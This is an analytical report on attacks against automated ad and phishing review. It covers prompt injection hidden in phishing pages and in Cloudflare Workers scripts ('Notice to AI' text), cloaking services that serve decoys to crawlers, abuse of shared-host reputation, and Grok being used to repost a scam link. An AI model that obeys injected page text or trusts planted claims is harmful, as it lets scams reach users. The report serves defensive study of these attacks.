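Koide and colleagues at the Japanese telecommunications group NTT and Tokyo Metropolitan University built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. They wrote 25 texts meant to mislead or disrupt a detector and put each one in eight places on each brand's page, which made 2,000 test pages. Each of four models received a page's source code, screenshot and web address, and had to classify the page as phishing or legitimate. The researchers tried a short prompt with only the question and a detailed one with instructions for inspecting the address, appearance and code. When the pages contained no injected text, all four models classified every page as phishing in five rounds.

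They repeated the experiment on 25 real phishing pages, again choosing only pages that every model recognised beforehand. Three kinds of injected text in three kinds of location gave 225 altered versions. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the models had no special defence. (The researchers also tested a defence of their own, InjectDefuser.)

| Model | Test pages, short prompt | Test pages, detailed prompt | Real pages, short prompt | Real pages, detailed prompt |
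|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 39.9% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 65.1% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 84.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 64.7% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 45.3% |

With the short prompt, hidden text caused even the most resistant model to fail on two in five test pages. More careful instructions cut GPT-5's failures to a quarter of that rate, helped Llama and Gemma much less, and made Grok fail more often on the test pages. GPT-5 failed more often on the real pages than on the test pages, but the real pages carried a smaller selection of hidden texts, so the difference doesn't show that real pages are easier to attack.

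These percentages are averages over texts the researchers chose, not the probability that a real scammer would succeed. A scammer might choose less effective texts, or try several on a similar model and keep the best. The 225 altered pages came from only 25 originals, so they amount to fewer than 225 independent tests. All four models date from 2025, so none is current.

Koide and colleagues consider their test hard for the attacker because the pages were easy to recognise as fakes, with famous brands and addresses made of random letters. That argument holds for false verdicts, because text that misleads a model about an obvious fake should mislead it more easily about a doubtful page. The argument is weaker for refusals and unreadable answers, which the overall rates also count as successful attacks, because a model can produce a garbled answer however obvious the fraud is.

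Giving a model a narrower task does not guarantee a reliable answer. When the models only had to spot a request for login details or name the brand, attacks succeeded on 2.5 to 25 per cent of 40 test pages, depending on the model and the task. The sample is too small for precise rates.

### Why injections from the open web did so much worse

The NTT results look alarming compared with those of Khodayari and colleagues, who gave 13 models real injections from their survey. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The worst result, 8 per cent, came from small models reading plain text. Closed commercial models did so in 0.6 per cent of runs.

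Different ways of counting explain part of the gap. Khodayari and colleagues counted a success only when the model followed the hidden instructions. They recorded 654 errors separately, eight times the number of successes. The NTT team would have counted a missing verdict as a success.

The injected texts also differed greatly. The NTT researchers wrote theirs to undermine one particular judgement, and some of the texts gave a false explanation of the page rather than an order. The survey's injections were mostly demands for nonsense, addressed to no particular system, and a model summarising a page can fairly easily recognise such demands as irrelevant. Neither rate is a general measure of prompt injection. For an ad platform, the lower rate may be a reasonable guide to the effect of stray instructions on ordinary websites, but the glasses page is more like the NTT tests because its author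 wrote for an ad checker.

The result can also depend on how much authority the prompt gives the page. In October 2026, Andrews tested three of Anthropic's Claude models as coding agents on pages whose headers contained instructions. By default, the models noticed the instructions and did not act on them, but when the user had asked them to comply with instructions from the site, they did so in seven of nine runs. Nobody would tell an ad reviewer to obey the landing page, but a prompt that asks it to consider the advertiser's own explanation also gives the page some authority.

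### When the hidden text gives the attacker away

The glasses page is one of at least two known attempts to influence an automated reviewer. Cloudflare, which runs websites and software for its customers, found another in material that it reviews itself. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a script that a customer had uploaded to Workers, the company's service for running code. The script contained thousands of lines headed "Notice to AI", in several languages, meant to persuade an automated auditor that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's analysts found it in March 2026 during a surge of scripts that used Workers to relay internet traffic.

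To test the method, Cloudflare's researchers added similar notices, in varying amounts, to 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. They asked seven models to classify the scripts, in 18,400 requests altogether. On average, the models detected 67.3 per cent of the scripts with nothing added, and 53.3 per cent in the conditions that most favoured the attacker. Average detection rose to 99 per cent when the notices made up a large part of the file, which Cloudflare attributes to the models treating so many assurances as a sign of fraud.

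Those averages may not compare similar scripts. Cloudflare grouped the results by the proportion of the file that the notices took up, and the same notice takes up more of a short script than of a long one. The models caught nearly all the short scripts and few of the very long ones, regardless of any notices. Differences in script length between the groups therefore probably explain some of the fall to 53.3 per cent and some of the rise to 99.

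The results for individual models are easier to interpret, and they differ in direction. Adding a modest number of notices lowered the detection rate of one of the cheaper models from 90 to 67 per cent. Small numbers of notices had little effect on one of the most advanced models, but a thousand raised its detection rate from 67 to 76 per cent. The added text can therefore backfire, and an attacker who doesn't know which model will read it can't be sure whether it will lower or raise detection.

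Cloudflare excluded answers in the wrong format, which some of the advanced models gave when there were the most notices. Its detection rates therefore overstate how much would be caught by a system that lets a script run when the model gives no usable verdict.

The sample also contained no harmless scripts, so the 99 per cent figure doesn't show that the models could tell a deceptive notice from an innocent one. A model that flagged every file containing a notice to AI as malicious would have scored very well on this test, but it might also have flagged the scripts of honest programmers who leave notes for their AI coding tools.

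### How far these results apply to ad review

The phishing study is closer to ad review in what the model reads. Like the model in that study, the reviewer that Ahmed and colleagues tested at Meta received the text and screenshots of a page controlled by a potential fraudster. Cloudflare's scripts are less like landing pages, but the setting is closer to ad review because the company was checking what its own customers had submitted. Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that a reviewer model would be immune to text on a landing page. They are much less useful for estimating how many bad ads would get through.

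One reason is that a model that knows a brand's real web address can tell when a fake login page is at the wrong one, whereas a shop that takes money and ships nothing may contain no contradiction to find. Hidden instructions can change the verdict only if the model would otherwise have caught the ad, and scam ads are often harder to catch than imitations of famous login pages. Even without hidden instructions, Meta's experimental reviewer passed about one misleading ad in fifteen. When the evidence against an ad is weaker, hidden instructions would change the verdict more easily, but the scammer would also need them less.

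A success rate against one model can overstate the risk to the whole system, because ad platforms also use information that the landing page cannot alter. Koide and colleagues gave their models no account history, whereas Google's ad review uses the account's age and past violations. If an injection flips the page model's verdict 40 per cent of the time and the other checks independently stop half of those ads, 20 per cent get through. These numbers are only illustrative, and real checks are unlikely to be independent.

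How much the other checks help depends on how the platform combines them. If any one of them can block an ad, an injection that changes the page model's verdict may achieve nothing. If the model's verdict can override a warning, as in Google's 2024 system for clearing flagged advertisers, the injection becomes more valuable because it also overrides warnings from other checks. Account history protects a platform only when it contains something suspicious. If a fraudster gets hold of an old account with a clean record, the check on the landing page may be the main obstacle left.

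## What if the reviewer is shown a different page from the one users see?

Cloaking, or showing reviewers one page and users another, works without influencing the reviewer model. The model may correctly judge the page it receives, but that page is a harmless decoy the scammer has prepared for the crawler.

Google tells publishers, the owners of websites and apps that carry its ads, that a cloaked ad starts with harmless content and a harmless landing page, then changes when it runs, often into a fake news story or celebrity endorsement. Publishers who notice one can't use Google's tools to look up or block the real landing page, because the ad on their site "differs from the ad known to our systems". Google asks them to send a screenshot and the ad's click link instead.

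### Pages that change after approval

The simplest method is to swap the page after review. A scammer with a fake garden furniture shop could put up a gardening blog, wait for approval and then replace it with the shop. During review every visitor sees the blog, even one on an ordinary home connection, so more thorough checking at that stage would reveal nothing. The platform would discover the swap if it checked the page again while the ad was still running.

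The same pattern recently appeared in Apple's App Store, with apps instead of landing pages. *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads* (Saleh, 2026) describes 19 apps, released within 12 days, that passed Apple's review as harmless tools. A remote switch then turned them into a fake version of Meta's Ads Manager. According to a passage quoted in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026), the apps opened Facebook's real login page and took over the user's logged-in session. Apple had approved them as tools such as a quotes app and a shop ledger.

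Two of the apps also appeared in the top ad position in App Store searches, above Meta's real app. Tsai reasonably counts this as a separate failure. One of the advertised apps was two weeks old, had no ratings and used an icon resembling Meta's. A reviewer could have noticed all of that without knowing about the switch. Even when cloaking hides the destination, a reviewer can still inspect the ad and the account behind it.

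### Pages chosen for each visitor

A site can also keep the decoy and the scam online at the same time and send each visitor one or the other, based on details such as their network, location and device. A reviewer who checks again a week later from the same place then sees the same decoy. The security company Guardio described an early version, in which scammers kept a site clean for policy checks while the server immediately redirected people who had clicked the ad.

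Honest businesses also send visitors to different pages, for example to match their language or phone, so scammers can use ordinary commercial software to do this. *Inside Keitaro Abuse* (2026), a study by the security companies Infoblox and Confiant, examined the misuse of Keitaro, a program that advertisers use to track and route visitors. Over four months from October 2025, the companies found about 15,500 domains with malicious Keitaro installations, including sites that people reached through spam and hacked web pages. In data on 275 million ad impressions, they found nearly 2,000 such domains behind malicious ads.

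Some of these installations only tracked or routed visitors. One group that advertised fake debt relief and Medicare benefits used Keitaro without cloaking and tried to blend in with legitimate marketing. A reviewer model that reads this group's pages sees the same claims that users see, so a better model might catch more of the group's ads.

In other cases, the filtering starts one click beyond the landing page. Infoblox and Confiant found that ads for tech support scams usually led to an uncloaked page with a quiz or a large "CONTINUE" button. From there, the site sent targeted visitors to a false virus warning with a phone number to call, and the rest to a harmless site. A crawler that stops at the landing page sees the same page victims do but misses the scam, so the reviewer's copy has to match what users see at every step.

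### One bad link among many

An ad can also hide a scam without changing any page. *The Scam Ad Machine* (2026), by Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues at the security company Gen, examined 14.5 million ads that ran on Meta's platforms in the EU and UK over 23 days. Its second part describes ads with several products and links. Most of the links lead to real marketplaces such as Amazon or Etsy, but one leads to a fake shop or another scam.

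The reviewer's chance of finding a scam depends on how many links it follows. If one of an ad's ten links leads to a scam, checking one link at random gives a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Checking five raises the chance to 50 per cent, and checking all ten guarantees it, provided the reviewer recognises the scam and the site doesn't cloak it. The reviewer must also let one bad destination outweigh nine good ones. If it judges the ad as a whole, it might treat the bad link as unimportant.

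Gen considers this problem solvable because a platform can inspect every linked domain and compare it with what the ad displays. Its researchers still found large volumes of these ads running at once, often from new advertisers with little history, but they give no count. They studied the ads from outside Meta, so they could not tell whether its systems had skipped the bad links or had fetched them and received decoy pages.

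Gen also found ads that displayed a trusted domain but sent users to an unrelated one. Meta can follow the click and see where it leads. Outside researchers may not be able to, because the interface Meta uses to share ad data may give them only the displayed domain. An auditor who relies on that data could conclude that a scam ad leads to a well-known shop.

### The 1Campaign service

Scammers can rent cloaking as a service. Varonis' *1Campaign* (2026) describes a cloaking service designed for malicious Google ads. A developer had maintained it for more than three years, with customer support on the messaging app Telegram. The service gives each visitor a fraud score from 0 to 100, selects which page to send, and logs the result on a dashboard. It also includes a tool for launching both harmless and malicious search ads.

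In one campaign, the service let through 10 of the 1,676 visitors it counted and blocked the other 99.4 per cent. Another of Varonis's screenshots shows the main dashboard, which listed about 4,300 visitors and a block rate of 99.2 per cent, though this total may include the same campaign.

Varonis, a security company, takes these rates as a sign of how well such tools exclude security systems. The rates alone are weak evidence for that, because the totals don't separate Google's reviewers from researchers, stray bots and ordinary people outside the campaign's target countries. A filter could also reach 100 per cent by blocking everyone, including the intended victims. It is unclear how many of the ten visitors who got through were potential victims.

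In the visitor log, some visits from Microsoft's network in Amsterdam received a fraud score of 0, the lowest possible, but the service still blocked them. Varonis infers that the service recognised them as automated scanners regardless of their score. The service also automatically gave high scores to visitors from Google and several cloud providers. A crawler could therefore imitate an ordinary browser very well and still get the decoy because of its network.

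### Why a hundred visits may count as one

Suppose, for illustration, that each review visit has a 0.6 per cent chance of receiving the real page. This matches the share of all visitors that 1Campaign let through, and the chance for a visit from Google's own network was probably lower. The chance that a visit gets the decoy is then 0.994. If the visits are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets the real page is:

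1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

The chance of at least one success is about 45 per cent, and it rises to 95 per cent with 500 visits. Since the platform needs only one success, repeated visits look like a good defence, at least for ads that already seem suspicious enough to justify them.

But the calculation assumes that the visits are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the odds for the next. If all 100 come from a network that the filter recognises, they all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, the filter decides by network alone and all 100 visits receive the same page, so the chance of seeing the real page is still 0.6 per cent, the same as for a single visit.

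Spreading the 100 visits evenly over ten unrelated networks would raise the chance to only about 6 per cent, if visits from the same network still succeed or fail together. Defenders gain much more from a visit through a new network than from another visit through one they have already used. New networks may not stay useful for long, because scammers share what they learn. Infoblox and Confiant found lists of known bot addresses circulating in advertising forums and on the code-sharing site GitHub.

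A crawler that identifies itself is especially easy to filter. Advertisers can exempt OpenAI's crawler from their firewalls only because their servers can recognise it, and a dishonest advertiser can use the same information to send it a decoy page. Identifying the crawler lets honest site owners check that a visitor really comes from the platform, but a platform that wants to detect cloaking also needs visits that the advertiser can't recognise.

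Varonis advises defenders to vary their networks and browsers and to interact with pages as a person would. It sells a scanner that does this, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but the advice follows from how the filter worked. Confiant instead runs its code on publishers' pages in real visitors' browsers, so it can record the ads those visitors receive. However, it can't detect a malicious ad until someone has received it.

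### When two copies of a page differ

If two visits produce different pages, the difference may be innocent. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites both as an ordinary browser and as a program that identified itself as ChatGPT's page fetcher. The two visitors got the same page on 74 per cent of sites. On 5 per cent the program got an altered page, and on 21 per cent the site refused it. A platform that treated every refusal or difference as cloaking would wrongly accuse many honest sites. Sites might refuse the platform's crawler less often than they refused the program in this study, since advertisers have a good reason to let it in.

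Pages also change between visits because of rotating headlines, tests of new designs and the ads they carry. In the study, a simple comparison wrongly flagged 7.2 per cent of sites. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues visited each page several times as the same browser, measured how much it varied, and counted only larger differences. This brought false alarms below 1 per cent, and the method still found 97 per cent of the differences they had planted.

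The main comparison was designed to find sites that react to a visitor's declared name, so both visits came from the same network. A filter that recognised that network would send the decoy both times, so the comparison would show no difference.

### Decoy pages written by AI

The decoy must also pass review. Malwarebytes' *AI-generated malvertising “white pages” are fooling detection engines* (2024) describes two Google Search ad campaigns that used AI to make decoys, which scammers call white pages. One campaign targeted Securitas OneID users and showed reviewers a company website in which everything was artificial, including the faces of the staff. The other advertised Parsec, a remote desktop program popular with gamers. A parsec is also an astronomical unit of distance, and the decoy page was full of Star Wars-inspired artwork.

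Malwarebytes predicted that a person would easily see through such pages but that a computer would probably approve them. It reported no test of a reviewer model, and a current model might well detect that an ad for remote desktop software leads to a page about space. The experimental reviewer that Ahmed and colleagues built at Meta checks for this kind of mismatch. There would be no such mismatch if the decoy page were also about remote desktop software.

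More recent decoys cover a wide range of subjects. Infoblox and Confiant describe a tech support scammer who used AI-generated pages about Taylor Swift, shoes, pillows and board games to suit many different searches and ads. Tech support scammers also copied the websites of real marketing agencies. The companies found a gambling operation, in internet traffic data rather than in ads, that sent unwanted visitors to a site closely resembling that of a small mobile game company. Confiant had tracked the scammer who used AI since November 2023, so AI-generated decoys may be older than the Malwarebytes report.

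These cases show that scammers still use AI-made decoys, but they don't measure whether such decoys pass review more often than copied ones. AI's likely advantage is that it makes original material easy to produce. Malwarebytes notes that scammers used to take staff portraits from stock photo libraries or steal them from Facebook profiles. A platform can sometimes trace such pictures to their source, but a newly generated face has no earlier copy to find. Platforms also can't simply reject AI-generated sites, because honest businesses make them too.

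### Why a better model is not enough

Evidence of cloaking against live ad platforms is much stronger than evidence of hidden instructions. In February 2026, Meta sued an advertiser in Vietnam, alleging that it used cloaking to get around ad review (Meta, 2026). Meta says the ads offered cheap goods from brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey, and that people then gave their card details, received nothing and were charged repeatedly. These are allegations, but Meta reviewed the ads and holds the records. Unit 42 had no comparable evidence for the military glasses page.

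*From W-2 to BYOVD*, by the security company Huntress, describes Google ads aimed at people searching for US tax forms. The campaign used two commercial cloaking services to keep out researchers and scanners, and it installed remote-access software on victims' computers. Huntress counted more than 60 such remote-access sessions among its customers. Confiant's figures suggest that cloaking is used more widely. Infoblox reports that eight of the roughly 30 malicious advertising groups that Confiant was tracking used Keitaro for cloaking or routing. Some cloaked campaigns that Confiant couldn't attribute to a known group reached tens of millions of impressions.

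None of these cases identifies the software that approved the ads, so they don't show how often cloaking gets past an LLM in particular. This matters less than it would for hidden instructions, because no model can judge a page it never receives, and an employee who opens the link on the company's network and gets the same decoy can't judge it either. Cloaking can also delay action after a complaint because, as Infoblox points out, service providers usually try to confirm a report of abuse themselves, which is difficult when the site sends them a decoy.

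Better models can still help by comparing the ad with the page, examining the account or finding traces of a redirect. Meta uses AI to analyse cloaking and says its latest tools reject cloaked ads more quickly, but it published no detection rate with that claim. If the page shown to the reviewer matches the ad and the account looks clean, the model has little evidence of cloaking until someone obtains the page users see.

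A scammer could combine the two methods by putting hidden instructions only on the page sent to the reviewer. Chen and colleagues found that text written only for AI readers was rare on the sites they studied. Someone who can already send the reviewer a decoy has little reason to add such text, and doing so is risky because the platform may keep a copy of what its crawler fetched. A hidden request for approval would be strong evidence of intent, unlike an ordinary decoy such as a gardening blog.

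## Does a reputable web address or account vouch for what it carries?

Even when the crawler receives the same page as users, that page may seem safer than it is because of its address. Domain reputation is an estimate of how far to trust a web address, based on signs such as its age, its security certificate and whether it appears on a list of dangerous sites. It is easy to check and hard to fake, because a scammer can write anything on a page but can't change when its domain was registered.

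Google's ad system uses one such list, Safe Browsing. According to Google's *Abusing the ad network*, a site that Safe Browsing has disabled can serve ads again once its owner has fixed the malware and had the domain removed from the list.

Language models also treat the address as evidence. In examples from *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025), a model explaining its verdicts counted an address on a shared hosting service against one page and a bank's matching domain in favour of another. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes detectors that flag a page if it presents itself as a brand but isn't on one of the brand's domains. This works well against a fake bank on a new domain, but not when the brand lets the public publish on its own domain.

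At best, the domain shows who owns the address, not who wrote the page or where its buttons lead. If the garden furniture shop has its own domain, it probably also writes the page and takes orders there. If it uses a free site builder, the builder owns the domain, the shop writes the page, and a payment company on another domain may take the money. Both arrangements are normal, but a reviewer can't judge the shop by the builder's reputation.

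A model that judges a domain by its name is also relying on words chosen by whoever registered it. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) gave five models misspelled versions of 64 brand names, with added words claiming that the address was safe or approved, and compared the results with those for unrelated words of the same length. In one setting, claims of safety lowered a Llama model's alert rate by 45.3 percentage points, even though the prompt included the brand's real domain. The largest Gemma model was unaffected in the same setting. Claims of approval often had the opposite effect, and in another setting they raised the Llama model's alert rate by 65.6 points. The models saw only the names, so a reviewer that also reads the page might do better.

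### What a page inherits from its host

A page on a free site builder inherits the age and certificate of the builder's domain. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*, Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2022) checked 4,656 phishing pages on such services by hand. The median domain age was 13.7 years, compared with 71 days for the same number of phishing pages on their own domains. One fake page on Google Sites, Google's free site builder, had the same certificate as YouTube.

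The researchers then followed 31,405 more of these pages, which people had shared on Twitter and Facebook in 2022 and 2023. They report that Safe Browsing caught 18.4 per cent within a week, compared with 74.2 per cent of phishing pages on their own domains. However, their separate figures for each site builder work out to about 45 per cent overall. Safe Browsing caught a smaller share of the pages on free hosts by either figure, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Borrowed reputation may not explain the whole gap, since these pages are also harder to find. For example, they don't appear as new entries in the public certificate logs that security companies watch.

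*Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) reports that phishing on free hosting accounts had grown again, and attributes the appeal of these accounts partly to the trust that businesses place in the hosts' domains. Kaspersky (2026) counted more than 390,000 phishing attacks in 12 months that used legitimate cloud platforms. Both findings cover phishing in general, not ads.

Google has rules to stop ads from borrowing another site's name. Its *Destination requirements* require an ad's displayed domain to match the domain of its landing page, and a site on a shared domain to use a subdomain that distinguishes it from the others. The subdomain rule dates from January 2010, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Display URLs for Hosted Domains Must Include Sub Domains* (2010). Its examples were blogs on Blogspot and WordPress, where each blog has its own subdomain.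 On Google Sites, everyone's pages share the subdomain sites.google.com, so the subdomain identifies the service but not the author.

### The Cloud Console ad

In October 2026, David Vallejo, the founder of a company that makes debugging tools for Google's tags, wrote on LinkedIn that he had fallen for a phishing page (Rijo, 2026, *Analytics engineer phished through Google ad for Google Cloud Console*). He had searched Google for "cloud console", the control panel for Google's cloud computing service, and clicked an ad. The ad took him to a copy of the console's home page hosted on sites.google.com.

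The login button on that page led to a lookalike domain, apparently registered in August. Its server relayed his input to Google's real login service and returned the responses, so everything behaved normally. Such a relay can read a password, a one-time code and the cookie that keeps a user logged in. Vallejo noticed almost immediately, changed his password and reported no loss. Google owned the landing page's domain, but an attacker had written the page and controlled the site it led to.

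The evidence that an ad led there is Vallejo's own account, with a screen recording that Rijo did not review. Vallejo also reproduced the attack in a newly installed browser, so a malicious extension is an unlikely cause. The ad ran, which suggests that it passed review, but the post does not name the advertiser or show what the reviewing system received. The system may have counted the page's Google address in its favor. It may have loaded the fake page without following the login button, or it may have received a decoy through cloaking. It is also unknown whether the review involved a language model.

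Malwarebytes' *The great Google Ads heist* (2025) describes earlier ads of this kind, which imitated Google Ads itself and led to fake pages on Google Sites. Because the real and fake pages were both under google.com, the ads could display the real address without strictly breaking the rule on matching domains. Malwarebytes reported more than 50 ads from one group within days, yet the group always had at least one running. That group also used a paid service to detect fake traffic, so cloaking is a plausible explanation for the later case too. In January 2025, Google's Ads Liaison, Ginny Marvin, responded that Google prohibits such ads and that she had passed the report on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Scary Google Ads Phishing Scam* (2025).

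Domain reputation could still have helped in Vallejo's case if the reviewing system had applied it to the login page. The login page's domain was at most a little over two months old. Google forbids landing pages that redirect to another domain, but the published rule doesn't make clear whether this covers a button the user has to click. A ban on all such buttons would affect honest shops that send customers to a payment company. But a fake Google page that sends Google logins to a new domain is much easier to tell apart from ordinary business.

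### Shared chats on AI companies' domains

AI companies also host pages made by their users. *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a campaign the company tracked in 2026 that used Google ads to reach people searching for AI tools. The attackers began with pages on GitLab's free hosting service, then moved in May to claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's AI assistant, where users can publish a conversation at a public address. The attackers' conversations posed as help from sources such as Apple Support and told readers to paste a command into their computer's terminal. The command installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

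Trend Micro couldn't reproduce the sponsored search results, but the addresses it recorded contained Google's identifiers for ad campaigns and clicks. It counted 626 hits on the claude.ai chats and calls the visitors victims, though a hit doesn't show that anybody pasted the command. Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the chats, and began adding protections to the sharing feature after Trend Micro notified it.

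ChatGPT's shared conversations have had the same problem. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), an alert on an Azerbaijani government website, describes Google ads that led to a fake outage notice on chatgpt.com. The notice directed people to malware disguised as the ChatGPT desktop app.

Ad review can still use automated checks against malicious chats shared on claude.ai, although Trend Micro concludes that the move to that site left defenders with only the vigilance of users. The address of a shared chat differs from those of Anthropic's own pages, so software can recognise that a user made it. The text also told people to run an unreadable command, which a reviewer model could notice if it received the same page users saw. Trend Micro recommends that Google strengthen verification for ads that lead to shared AI conversations or GitLab subdomains.

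### Why not block shared hosts?

A platform could refuse every ad that leads to a shared host. Scammers would then have to buy domains, which cost money and look new. But the rule would also exclude honest businesses that can't afford their own website or don't know how to build one.

None of these studies counts honest advertisers on shared hosts, but Saha Roy and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how a complete ban on those hosts would affect harmless pages. They collected 4.5 million links from Twitter and Facebook to sites under another domain, and at least two security tools flagged about 34,700 of them, or about 0.8 per cent. The tools will have missed some phishing pages, the collection may include companies' ordinary subdomains, and scammers may be more common among advertisers. Even if the true share were ten times higher, a ban would still affect far more harmless pages than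 phishing pages.

The objection is a strong argument against a complete ban, but it doesn't justify trusting every page on a shared host because of the host's reputation. A reviewing system could ignore the host's age and certificate and instead assess the page, the advertiser and where the page sends visitors next. It could add checks when a page on a shared host imitates a famous brand or asks for a login. The furniture shop would rarely trigger those checks, but a phone repair shop that mentions Apple might, so some false positives would remain.

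Google may show ads from some advertisers without a track record less often, which is a milder measure than a ban. Under its *Limited ad serving* policy, this can happen when, for example, an ad refers to another brand and the relationship is unclear. Google's *Our new policy to help guide advertisers and build trust with users* presents the limit as a way for well-intentioned newcomers to earn trust before their campaigns reach everyone. Newcomers lose sales while the limit lasts, and Google says it can't predict how long that will be. Fewer people see a phishing ad under the limit, but the ad can still run.

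### Stolen and rented accounts

When Google decides which advertisers to exempt from those limits, it considers the account's age, compliance record and identity verification, and a criminal who takes over the account gets all three.

In the 2025 campaign, Malwarebytes found that some of the fake Google ads came from hacked accounts with hundreds of legitimate ads, including the account of a popular Taiwanese electronics company. The campaign was also meant to steal more advertiser accounts, so one stolen account could pay for the ads used to steal the next. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes another campaign that targeted advertiser accounts.

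Scammers don't always need to steal an account. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Dekker collected about 52,000 search ads over 24 days and found that people were renting out or reselling verified Google Ads accounts. Dekker flagged 7.9 per cent of the ads as abusive, but that figure is a poor measure of fraud because more than nine in ten of the flagged ads came from affiliates, marketers who earn commission by sending shoppers through their own links. Only 379 ads, or 0.7 per cent of the total, fell into the other categories, such as phishing and fake tech support.

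User reports can correct an account's good record, and Google now takes them "especially seriously" for search ads, according to TechWyse's *Google Search Ads Can Now Lose Reach Over Trust Signals*. But reports arrive only after people have seen the ad, and they don't always lead to action. Malwarebytes saw one advertiser still active after 30 reports. A report against one ad may also not count against its landing page. Spider's Web's *Przepuścił 100 mln fałszywych reklam. Tak Google pomagał oszustom straszyć internautów* (2026) covers a New York University and Radboud University study that found Google could remove one reported ad and leave dozens of others leading to the same page.

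### When the platform's own assistant repeats a link

On the social network X, scammers used an account's reputation without taking the account over. X allowed only text, images and video in promoted posts, to stop advertisers from spreading malicious links. In September 2025 Nati Tal, the head of Guardio's research team, described a workaround he called "Grokking". The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) explains how it worked.

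Scammers promoted videos that used adult content as bait and put a link in the small "From:" field below each video. They then replied to the post and asked Grok, X's AI assistant, where the video came from. Grok read the field and published the link in its answer. X apparently did not scan that field for links, though it's possible that it ran a scan that missed them.

The field contained a link but no instructions, so this was not prompt injection. Training Grok to ignore hidden instructions would not have helped, because it was answering an ordinary question with information from the post. It needed to treat the link as an unverified claim by the advertiser and check it before repeating it.

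The link looked more trustworthy in Grok's answer because the platform's own account had posted it, rather than an unknown advertiser. Tal called that account "system-trusted". The answer also appeared below a post that the scammers had paid to promote, so the post's audience could see it. X ran the account, but the scammers had chosen the link, which led through dubious ad networks to fake CAPTCHA tests and data-stealing malware. Tal said that Grok's answer also improved the link's search ranking and domain reputation. This is plausible, but the coverage includes no measurement of either.

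Guardio told The Hacker News that it had found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. The accounts usually posted for several days before X suspended them. Some of the ads got millions of impressions, according to Digitpatrox's *Threat actors abuse X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*, a repost of a BleepingComputer report. The suggested fixes were to scan every field, block hidden links and have Grok check links against blocklists. Tal had reported the problem to X but received only unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers had the report. X had not answered BleepingComputer's questions when the article appeared.

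## Can a reviewer be misled by favourable evidence found elsewhere on the web?

A shop that takes money and ships nothing can have its own domain, a clean account and a landing page that matches its ads. Any evidence against it is probably elsewhere, such as in a customer's complaint, a company register or a regulator's warning. A reviewer that checks only the ad, the account and the shop's site will miss it.

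When Google judges advertisers, it also considers regulatory warnings, rulings, complaints about impersonation and consumer reviews. Fraudsters can buy reviews, which can count in their favour, but they can't easily get rid of the warnings, rulings and complaints that count against them.

### How ReDence checks a seller

*ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) describes software that investigates suspected scam websites, a task similar to ad review. One language model reads the site, lists the claims that need checking, and searches the web for company names, registration numbers, phone numbers and distinctive phrases. It can look up the domain's age, compare contact details with those on other sites, and look for business records, customer reviews and earlier scam reports. It also clicks buttons and fills in forms with invented details. A second model makes the quick choices, such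 as which search result to open or whether a finding supports a claim. Each investigation takes up to two minutes and produces a report that gives the source of every finding.

The researchers trained both small models on 1,746 investigations in which a model nearly seven times larger had reached the right verdict. One of the larger model's investigations concerned a trading site called PublicTrade, which claimed to be a registered British company and gave a company number. The official register showed that the number belonged to a retailer with no apparent connection to the site. The number also appeared on two other trading sites that people had already reported as scams. Because the number was genuine, a reviewer that only confirmed its existence would have counted it in the site's favour.

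In 26 of the 42 cases where the larger model passed a scam, it left doubts about the site unresolved and treated the lack of proof of fraud as a reason to call the site honest.

In the main test, Kaur and colleagues ran ReDence on 1,551 scam sites that people had reported to the Better Business Bureau, a North American organisation that collects complaints about businesses, and 1,500 honest sites from a web directory. ReDence passed 31 of the scams and flagged 47 of the honest sites. They report an accuracy of over 96 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the best existing detector they tested. A typical investigation took 44 seconds.

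People had already reported every scam in that test, so a web search might have turned up a complaint. A new scam ad may have no complaints yet, so the researchers' second trial is better evidence. In October 2026 they ran ReDence on 552,809 working websites that had recently obtained security certificates. It flagged 4,054, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams. They also checked 2,000 of the sites it had cleared and found one scam. At that rate, ReDence would have missed about 270 scams across all the cleared sites, though a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

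The second trial produced only 12 false positives. At the first test's rate, about 3 per cent of honest sites, it would have produced some 17,000. The difference is probably because the researchers chose honest sites for the first test that matched the scams' lines of business, while most new websites look nothing like a scam. An ad platform's review queue is probably closer to the first test, since nearly all the advertisers in it are selling something.

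Of the 47 honest sites that ReDence flagged in the first test, 14 were new online shops with young domains, few reviews and little business history. A shortage of outside evidence therefore counts against honest new shops. It would also count against new scam shops, so scammers have a reason to supply that evidence themselves.

### Evidence that comes from the seller

Planted evidence is favourable material, such as fake reviews, that someone creates elsewhere on the web to make an advertiser look legitimate. Like the false descriptions on some phishing pages, it works if the model believes it and doesn't need to contain instructions to the model. Scammers use similar material on their own pages, such as trust seals that the named organisations never issued.

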